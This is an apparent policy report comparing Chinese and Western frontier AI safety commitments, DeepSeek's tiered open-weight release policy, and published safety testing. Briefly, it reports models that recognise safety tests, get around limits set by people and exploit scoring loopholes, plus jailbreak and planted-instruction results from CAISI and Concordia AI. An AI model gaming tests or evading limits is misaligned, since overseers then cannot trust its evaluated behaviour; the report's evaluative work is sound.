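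Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek was part of this second round. AI Frontiers calls it "conspicuously absent", while Concordia AI writes that the five newcomers joined the original seventeen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed DeepSeek under the July 2025 version. The organisers may have carried over the old signatures without asking DeepSeek to sign again. The revised text adds hardly anything to what DeepSeek promised in 2024, so its commitments are nearly the same either way.

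### What the Chinese signatories published

In October 2025, eight months after the Paris deadline, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them. The record has improved only slightly since then, because of a company that did not sign the commitments.

| Developer | Seoul Commitments | Chinese commitments | Published safety framework |
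|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | May 2024 | December 2024 | None found by December 2026 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | December 2024 | None by December 2025; later record unclear |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | December 2024 | None by December 2025; later record unclear |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | December 2024 | Summary of a risk policy, December 2026 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | December 2024 | None by June 2026 |
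| Moonshot | Not signed | Not signed | None by December 2025; later record unclear |

The clearest evidence concerns Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and received a survey response from the company, recorded that Zhipu had signed the commitments but had not published a framework. Zhipu seems not to have published one since. In July 2026 Forkast reported that a new Zhipu plan included "extreme safety governance" as one of four priorities, but listing safety as a priority does not set a threshold.

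The latest evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is the December 2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that researches the risks of frontier models. It named both among the companies that had signed the commitments but not yet published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's index covers neither company, so either could have published a framework in 2026 without appearing in these surveys.

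DeepSeek released its policy summary on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It had not promised such a document. Zhipu, which had promised one, still had not produced it.

In August 2026 Zhipu nevertheless took a step that a framework might have required, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two cybersecurity tests and released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. This is evidence that Zhipu will delay a release for safety reasons. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what result would have made Zhipu wait longer, or whether it would also delay a model that could help with biological weapons.

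It is harder to judge whether companies kept the domestic commitments, because these set no deadlines and don't require any particular document. One commitment is to set up a specialised safety team, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu and Alibaba with having one. The same reviewers criticised the companies for leaving the greatest dangers to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". That guidance has so far set no thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a company that waits for it has no standard to apply.

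### The Western record

Most Western signatories have done better. Twenty companies signed at Seoul or joined later, three of them Chinese. METR lists frameworks for twelve of the other seventeen: nine American companies, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None of the three Chinese companies had published one, nor had Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States or the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices.

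Mistral is the closest Western parallel to Zhipu, since it signed the commitments on the same day and publishes the weights of many of its models. It still had no public framework in June 2026, even though it had also signed the EU's Code of Practice. Small size can't fully explain the Chinese signatories' failure to publish, because Magic, a start-up that joined on the same day as MiniMax, has published a policy.

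*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks and found their commitments so vague that readers could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach, but its promise to withhold a model has no exception for cases where a rival behaves worse.

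Such conditions mean that Chinese developers' conduct can affect safety in the United States. If a Chinese developer breaks a safety promise by publishing the weights of a highly capable model without strong safeguards, an American company that has kept its own promises could cite that release as a reason to relax its safeguards.

The same American companies have delayed some work in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. 刘 (2026) reports both cases in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* but still doubts that companies will apply their own rules strictly when safety conflicts with profit. The pauses lasted longer or came earlier in development than Zhipu's two-week delay, but they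 also depended on the companies' own judgement.

### Promises and obligations

By December 2026 Zhipu had missed the Seoul deadline by 22 months, and no authority could fine it or order it to publish. Under the Seoul text, Mistral was in the same position. A commitment that a company can ignore without penalty, apart from some embarrassment, is not an obligation comparable to those in Western frontier rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) made the related argument that, without a common regulatory minimum, a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards. Voluntary commitments therefore tend to bind companies that are already motivated to act safely.

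Defenders of voluntary commitments can answer that Western frontier law grew out of them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first company tried one out that September. The Seoul Commitments spread the practice the following year, and California made it compulsory for large developers from January 2026. In the British government's 2024 announcement of the commitments, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany them.

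California's law most closely resembles the Seoul text in its thresholds, but it omits the promise to withhold a dangerous model. The state can enforce that promise only if a company writes it into its own framework, so part of what companies promised at Seoul still depends on their good faith, even in the United States. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic now keeps two documents. One addresses its legal duties and uses roughly the same figures for deaths and damage as the state laws. The other is its older voluntary policy, which covers more extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence.

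China has also turned voluntary pledges into law. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the AI Industry Alliance, led by officials from CAICT, drafted recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline. According to Singer, these formed the basis of China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer also thinks the industry ministry's backing gives the 2024 commitments particular weight. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, about two to three years after the working groups' drafts. A similar interval would put a regulation based on the 2024 commitments in 2027, while the government is working on its planned AI law. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on one precedent, and because both earlier regulations dealt with content and consumer services, which Chinese regulators already knew well.

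A law built on the 2024 commitments would also have the same gaps. It could improve on voluntary promises by penalizing companies that did not have safety teams, test models before release and disclose their limitations. But unless the drafters added duties from another source, it would not require companies to look for catastrophic capabilities or to decide in advance when to hold a model back.

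California's legislators could consult frameworks that companies had already written, argued over and revised. The three Chinese companies that promised such documents have produced nothing comparable for Beijing's drafters to consult. The drafters would have to rely on two domestic examples, the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025 and DeepSeek's new policy.

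## How Chinese safety frameworks compare with Western ones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and DeepSeek's policy both cover dangers that China's content rules leave out, such as pathogens, large cyberattacks and models that escape control. DeepSeek based its red lines (levels of risk that a developer must not cross) on the laboratory's framework.

### The Shanghai framework

The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for all developers of general-purpose models and published the first version in July 2025. A developer that follows it identifies risks, sets thresholds, tests the model against them, adds safeguards, and decides who in the company is responsible for each step.

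Each threshold has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an outcome the drafters consider unacceptable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with ordinary monitoring. Between the lines, it should strengthen its safeguards and limit how people can use the model. Above the red line, it should suspend deployment and, if necessary, development, much as the Seoul signatories promised to do.

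The 2025 version drew red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek took five red lines across four domains from the later version 2.0. The drafters define them by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables the harm.

If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the enabling capability is its help with steps an amateur would otherwise fail. The threat source is the person who wants that help, although in a loss-of-control scenario it could be the model itself. The deployment environment includes any filters between the user and the model, and any tools the model can operate. The same model could therefore stay below a red line as a monitored online service and cross it once anyone can download the weights. This approach is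 realistic, but it makes the red lines harder to check, because two evaluators who agree on a test score may still disagree about who is likely to misuse the model.

The framework is not legally binding. The laboratory can apply it to its own models, and other developers can adopt as much of it as they like. It could still influence regulation, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. DeepSeek's use of the red lines would help Zhou argue that they are workable for a leading company.

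### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published its 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on 3 December 2026. It summarises an internal framework whose complete rules are not public. The next day 观察者网, a Shanghai news site, noticed that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. 观察者网 relied on copies that users had saved and gave no explanation for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting a mistake or reconsidering the policy, so it is unclear whether the published text still applies.

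The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each domain, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to 刘, DeepSeek asks the second question because a model that can deceive people differs from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is useful for a hosted service, where DeepSeek controls the model, but less reassuring for open weights, because a user can retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly.

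ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek approves hosted services and open-weight releases separately, so a model cleared for its website and API does not automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek can filter requests and answers on its own servers, but these filters don't come with the weights. The company therefore promises to test every open-weight candidate again without the filters.

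This test may not be severe enough, because it leaves in place the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to perform as well as possible on dangerous biological and cyber tasks, which is closer to what an attacker would do. DeepSeek's evaluators could do the same when they measure capability, but the promise to test without service filters doesn't require it.

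### The three tiers

DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each domain by comparing it with the strongest downloadable models and the leading closed models, which users can reach only through a controlled interface. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the grading does not use overall rankings. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

| Tier | Capability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
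|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment, including the test without service filters |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, the test without service filters, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek must record internally; the committee's approval |

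In the red-line analysis, evaluators assess how much risk remains after safeguards and how far that is from the red line. They record the severity and likelihood of the potential harm, how uncertain they are and why. They also record how much the release would add to existing risk and how it would add to the risk that builds up over time. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. The company therefore decides how large a margin to leave before the red line.

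DeepSeek promises not to go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can instead pause, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. This rule also covers hosted services, but the ban on L3 releases without a safety margin covers only open weights. DeepSeek could therefore sell online access to a model whose weights it considers too dangerous to publish.

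DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after a model is released. The most promising is filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because users would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge themselves. DeepSeek also relies on licences and terms of use that cover the four kinds of harm. But ChinaTechNews reports that the company mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose. Separate terms of use might add restrictions, though they would hardly deter someone planning an attack.

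### The ethics committee and the model card

An internal AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee oversees the policy, reviews major changes to it, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global, the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

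DeepSeek's committee may be partly a response to Chinese law. China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology require committees of at least seven people, and the April 2026 measures extended ethics reviews to companies' AI projects. If DeepSeek's committee also conducts these ethics reviews, Chinese regulators already have some authority over the body that decides on its riskiest releases.

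DeepSeek promises to keep the people who evaluate a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release, but the committee that approves the release includes product and operations staff, which limits its independence. Those staff may have good reasons to want a model out on time, especially if a competitor has just released one.

DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with each general-purpose release. Besides details such as the model's size, training data and intended uses, the card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy. It must also list the risk domains covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain why DeepSeek decided to release the model. Researchers could compare these reasons with their own tests, but they couldn't check the safety margin itself because DeepSeek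 doesn't promise to publish the full analysis.

### Grading a model

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and tests it in all four domains. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean more dangerous capabilities. The best open model and the best closed model may each vary by domain.

| Domain | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
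| Chemical and biological risks | 71 | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 48 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 35 | 58 | L2 |

The loss-of-control score belongs in L2 because the model only has to match the best open model to leave L1. The most important result is for chemical and biological risks, where the new model slightly outperforms the best closed model. An average would have hidden this result, because the new model's mean score of 52, against 49.5 for the open models and 68.5 for the closed ones, would put it in L2 overall.

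DeepSeek first considers the hosted service, whose filters stop nearly all requests for help with weapons. The evaluators judge the remaining risk acceptable, so the company can launch the chatbot once the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts its filing.

To assess whether DeepSeek can release the weights, the evaluators repeat the tests without filters. They find that the model could guide a novice through most of the steps of making a toxic agent, and they cannot agree whether the missing steps would stop a determined person. They therefore cannot show a safety margin, so DeepSeek must keep the weights private.

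The company then removes some chemical and biological material from the training data and retrains the model. The new version scores 58 in that domain, which is L1, and its other scores stay the same. It still needs strict safeguards, the committee's approval, and a red-line analysis for cyberattacks and loss of control. If the analysis finds the remaining risk acceptable and the committee agrees, DeepSeek can release the weights, perhaps to selected partners first.

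### A scale that moves

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have released, so a model's tier can fall even if the model doesn't change. The next table tracks two unchanging models through a year of hypothetical progress in cyber capabilities.

| | January | July | Following January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model | 55 | 68 | 84 |
| Best closed model | 80 | 90 | 96 |
| Tier of a model scoring 62 | L2 | L1 | L1 |
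| Tier of a model scoring 82 | L3 | L2 | L1 |

In January, DeepSeek may publish the stronger model only if it can show a safety margin. A year later, the same model can still break into the same systems but needs only an ordinary assessment, because someone has published a slightly better model.

The case for this approach is that a release adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable model. Suppose the first open model that can help with one kind of attack raises the yearly chance of a successful attack from 0.2 to 1 per cent. A second model of the same strength might raise it only to 1.05 per cent, because most attackers who want such help already have it. Blocking the second release would avoid only one-sixteenth as much risk as blocking the first, but would still deprive researchers, businesses and security teams of a useful model.

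Comparisons are also easier to make than absolute judgements. Evaluators can give two models the same questions and see which does better, but it is much harder to determine what score would show that a novice could make a weapon in a real laboratory with a model's help.

Western rules sometimes rest on the same reasoning. METR's (2025) sample framework requires strong protection for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as one already available to download. A thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model. A later version (METR, 2025) has a section on "similarly safe or safer models", an idea that also appears in the EU code.

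But the argument for a relative scale weakens when many small steps add up. Suppose the best open model scores 55, and five developers in turn each publish a model that scores four points higher than the last. Each release looks like a modest addition to what is already public, but together they raise the best open score to 75. DeepSeek is among the leading publishers of open weights, so it may sometimes compare a new model with its own previous release. Its requirement to record cumulative contributions addresses this problem if evaluators are willing to stop a release because of what earlier ones have already added.

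The scale also lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's checks. If a company with no safety policy publishes a model that can help make a pathogen, slightly weaker models drop into L1 in that domain. DeepSeek would no longer have to compare them with its red lines, even if they had crossed one. The general ban on releases with unacceptable risk would still apply, but evaluators would have no red-line analysis to help them recognize that the risk was unacceptable. Requiring a red-line analysis whenever a model passes some fixed score, whatever its tier, would close this gap.

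DeepSeek's moving scale makes more sense for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A fixed level of hacking skill may become less dangerous over time, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older model exploits. Defences against biological weapons improve more slowly, and a recipe that works today may still work in ten years.

### Comparison with OpenAI's framework

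OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework measures danger against fixed standards. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release therefore does not lower the model's rating. In the worked example, OpenAI's evaluators would assess whether the new model can help a novice make the toxic agent, and the best open model's score of 60 would not affect the rating.

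OpenAI tracks cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in addition to biological and chemical risks. It stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, so DeepSeek's policy is broader on manipulation. OpenAI's second level, "Critical", is above "High" and covers capabilities that could open entirely new routes to severe harm. Models at the "High" level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the "Critical" level also need them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

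The difference between the companies is smaller in practice than these definitions suggest, because OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. It promises to disclose this publicly and to remain more protective than that competitor. DeepSeek routinely uses comparisons with competitors and sets red lines to limit what they can justify, while OpenAI starts with fixed thresholds and allows comparisons as an exception. OpenAI's method is safer if several developers keep releasing slightly stronger models, because the public would at least learn that it had relaxed its safeguards.

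The seven questions that Western laws answer give the following results for the two companies' policies.

| Question | DeepSeek's policy | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Its own models, for online services and open weights | Its own frontier models, including some agents that it uses only internally |
| Harms | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, loss of control | Biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
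| Capability assessment | Yes, in each domain | Yes, in each category |
| Published framework | A summary, which DeepSeek's site no longer showed a day later | Yes |
| Incident reports | To its ethics committee | Separate duties under state law |
| Outside check | Optional outside experts; model cards include any external results | Optional outside evaluations |
| Breach | No penalty in the policy | California can fine the company for breaking the framework it must publish |

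DeepSeek's and OpenAI's policies are largely similar on the first four questions. They differ most on internal use. DeepSeek promises to assess models at important stages of training, but it ties committee approval to releases. A model that its own researchers used for months, even to build its successor, would not clearly need approval. OpenAI's policy covers internal agents when they represent a large advance in capability.

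The last row matters most to whether the obligations are comparable. If DeepSeek published the weights of an L3 model without a safety margin, it would break its own policy and embarrass itself, but nothing in the policy gives a Chinese authority grounds to fine it. California's law also requires OpenAI to publish and explain any important change to its framework within 30 days. DeepSeek's summary disappeared from its website within a day, and no comparable rule required the company to explain why.

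DeepSeek's policy could still have an effect. Its staff can cite a written rule when they object to a release, and outsiders can ask for the statement it promised in each model card. DeepSeek's next very capable open-weight release should show whether it keeps that promise. Other Chinese developers have also begun to respond to the same dangers. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced they would reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models.

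### How closely DeepSeek follows the EU code

DeepSeek's four domains nearly match the four risks that the EU code requires every signatory to assess. The only difference in scope is that DeepSeek omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI also leaves out of its main categories.

DeepSeek's definitions are even closer to the EU code's than its headings are. According to 赵, DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The policy links this to self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI systems. The EU code lists the same items in the same order. For chemical and biological weapons, both texts cover design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. For manipulation, both single out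 large populations and high-stakes decision-makers.

DeepSeek almost certainly based these lists on the EU code or on another text that borrowed from it, possibly version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. DeepSeek also uses the EU's term "systemic risk", though it mentions "frontier risk" as another name.

DeepSeek does not present this as compliance with EU law. It opens by justifying the policy with a growing body of research that suggests advanced general-purpose models may be able to cause harm on a systemic scale. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the aim as managing the risks of open weights while continuing to release them, and also does not mention European law.

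DeepSeek may nevertheless have had Europe in mind, since a developer that wants European customers would save work by using the code's categories from the start. It may also have borrowed from the code because few other public texts define these risks in such detail. In either case, DeepSeek has adopted the code's description of the risks without its outside supervision. Its evaluators report to the company's own committee, not to the AI Office.

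## What Chinese developers test and disclose in practice

DeepSeek has promised to publish a summary of its safety evaluations with each general-purpose model. That would be a big change, because Chinese developers have rarely published safety results for a particular model, and hardly ever by the time it was released.

### Counting published results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, which Reuters reported on 9 October.

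| What the company published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The second and third rows come from subtracting the published figures from one another.

The total of 857 models is misleadingly large. It averages about 95 per company, or one every three weeks for almost six years. Nobody builds a new frontier model that often, so most of the 857 must be smaller versions, specialised versions or updates. Suppose a company releases a model in six sizes, each in a basic version and a chat version, and publishes a thorough safety report on the largest chat model. It would score one out of twelve, or 8 per cent, despite having tested its most important model. Western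 frontier rules wouldn't require reports on the smaller models.

Disclosure at launch is low even under assumptions that favour the developers. If only one release in ten was a major model, there were about 86 major models. If all nine results published by launch day were for major models, about 10 per cent of those models had results at launch. Including later results would raise the share to 36 per cent at most.

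The lack of a published result also doesn't show that a company ran no test. China Economic Review notes that the companies could have tested models privately, and for many chatbots they must have, since the filing procedure requires content tests. Those results go to the regulator and aren't published. It is unclear whether the companies test for catastrophic capabilities, which the procedure doesn't require.

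### The Western comparison

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figures can't show how far Chinese companies trail American ones. Google and Meta also publish many small models, so the same method would probably give them low scores too.

The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which graded nine companies. It covers published policies and survey answers as well as test results.

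| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, but so did Mistral, and xAI barely passed. Three American companies are well ahead of everyone else, so the results don't show a divide between China and the West. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, the category closest to what Chinese regulators check.

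The index has its own biases. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its reviewers share that concern. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey, so reviewers had only public material on them. A company that tests privately but doesn't answer the survey will therefore get much the same grade as one that doesn't test.

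Two other surveys looked at narrower kinds of disclosure. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks involving their products or users. The gap is wide, but such reporting was voluntary, and the American Security Project treats China as a military rival. The AI Agent Index, compiled by researchers at several universities, examined thirty leading agents built mainly in the United States and China. Only four came with a safety document about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, so disclosure about agents is poor in both countries.

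### What government testers found

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in the material they were working on.

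CAISI is part of a government that wants customers to choose American AI, which is a reason to treat its comparisons with some care. But DeepSeek had published the weights, so anyone who doubted the numbers could run similar tests. A basic safety check would have revealed a weakness of that size, so DeepSeek either didn't run one or released the model despite the result. The evaluation doesn't make clear which.

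China's own testers found similar weaknesses. AI Safety in China reports further results from CAICT's 2025 tests of 15 Chinese coding models, in which non-experts often got working attack code. In 9.5 per cent of cases, the code could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. These results are harder to dismiss as politically motivated because CAICT is a Chinese state institute testing Chinese companies' models.

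CAICT also compared testing in China with testing abroad and found that the methods overlap. It found that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for a new round of tests in June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Because companies apply for these tests, those with the most to hide can choose not to take part, though the certificates give careful developers something to show customers.

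It is also uncertain how long such efforts last. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks after the publicity had faded. It acknowledged that it may have missed some updates, and that developers can run some of these benchmarks themselves without telling the organisation that made them.

### Concordia AI's tests

Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor. It tests Chinese and Western models on the same benchmarks and gives each a risk index in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index reflects both what a model can do and how safely it behaves, so a model that gets better at hacking but no better at refusing harmful requests will have a higher index.

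*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports the platform's first results, which cover the year to autumn 2025. The highest index reached by any model rose by 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biological risks, 17 per cent in chemical risks and 50 per cent in loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

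Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced the 2026 editions in May and August, and their results were mixed. In the first quarter, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, after Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed what it called a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes in the platform. A record index is also weak evidence about Chinese developers in particular, since a model from any country can set it.

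Concordia AI published its most detailed evidence on a Chinese company, the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), on 26 November 2026. The assessment tested one DeepSeek model in five areas, treating biological and chemical risks separately and adding harmful manipulation. It compared the model with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its April predecessor. It tested the DeepSeek model with and without guardrails, the extra protections around a hosted model.

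The model was less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in every area:

- It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- It beat human baselines on some biological tests and might help people solve problems in laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.
- It knew a good deal of chemistry, though other models did better on the hardest reasoning and on hazardous compounds.
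- Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's, but it was still more willing than the other models to argue for harmful positions.

The model's safeguards were weaker than this list suggests. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't get those guardrails. DeepSeek's policy, published a week later, would put this model in its lowest tier, which requires only an ordinary assessment. Concordia AI's results suggest that an ordinary assessment should still include determined attempts to bypass refusals.

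DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment on terms that look reasonable. They agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. OpenAI, by comparison, makes the final decision on which parts of outside evaluators' reports go into its safety documents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

However, if the "0813" in the model's name is its release date, the assessment came out 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model, whereas California expects large developers to publish a summary with the model. Concordia AI also tested the model only through its online interface, so it could measure how the model behaved without guardrails but not what the model could do after someone had retrained the weights to remove its refusals.

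Both Chinese and Western models sometimes recognise a test or get around limits people have set, according to Concordia AI and The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Good behaviour in tests is therefore only moderate evidence of good behaviour in use.

### Release decisions in 2026

Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is the clearest case of a Chinese developer changing its release plans because of a dangerous capability. The company announced the delay on 14 August 2026 and said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

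TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Zhipu credited the improvement to post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Post-training usually takes much less computation than the main run, so a threshold based on computation might have treated the two versions alike, even though Zhipu's own tests distinguished between them.

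MindStudio's *GLM 5.3 open weights release timing* suggests that Zhipu delayed the release so it could charge for online access while demand was highest, before anyone could run the model for free. Concern about hacking may also have been a motive, since Zhipu could have earned two more weeks of revenue without mentioning that risk. But the warning also advertised a model that Zhipu was selling on its cybersecurity skills.

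Customers could use GLM-5.3 online while Zhipu delayed publishing the weights, so the precaution applied only to copies that Zhipu couldn't monitor. It also ended when the weights were published, after which Zhipu could no longer choose who used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and that restriction has no end date.

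Another Zhipu model became popular under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Zhipu later confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash and released its weights. Until then, users who wanted to look up its safety record did not know which company to ask.

Other changes are harder to assess. The October issues of Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyber offence and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. If Moonshot's restrictions work by filtering requests on its own servers, they will not apply to downloaded copies. ByteDance's department could work on catastrophic risks, or on the content problems that any company with hundreds of millions of users already faces. Even so, Thorbecke (2026) concluded in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as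 a minor concern.

### Two readings of the record

Observers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 thought that Chinese developers treated safety as compliance and did little beyond what regulators check. The developers may instead test much more than they publish.

The index grades fit the compliance reading fairly well. Zhipu and Alibaba scored C- on current harms, which regulators care about, and F on risk assessment, which regulators have mostly not addressed. CAICT's remark about Chinese evaluations also supports this reading, as does a comment by Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research. He told the South China Morning Post that Chinese labs had concentrated on capability benchmarks while Western labs such as Anthropic invested heavily in alignment research. The state's plans may reinforce this pattern, since the industry ministry's new benchmark targets problems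 such as data leaks and hallucinations, as Chen reports.

In 2026, DeepSeek hired outsiders to test for biological risks and Zhipu held back weights, though no Chinese rule required either. DeepSeek has also described how it deals with agents that exploit loopholes in their scoring, although a company would want to fix that for the sake of its product too. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers found that Zhipu had shared more about its risk assessment than for the previous edition, which is some sign that companies were testing privately before 2026.

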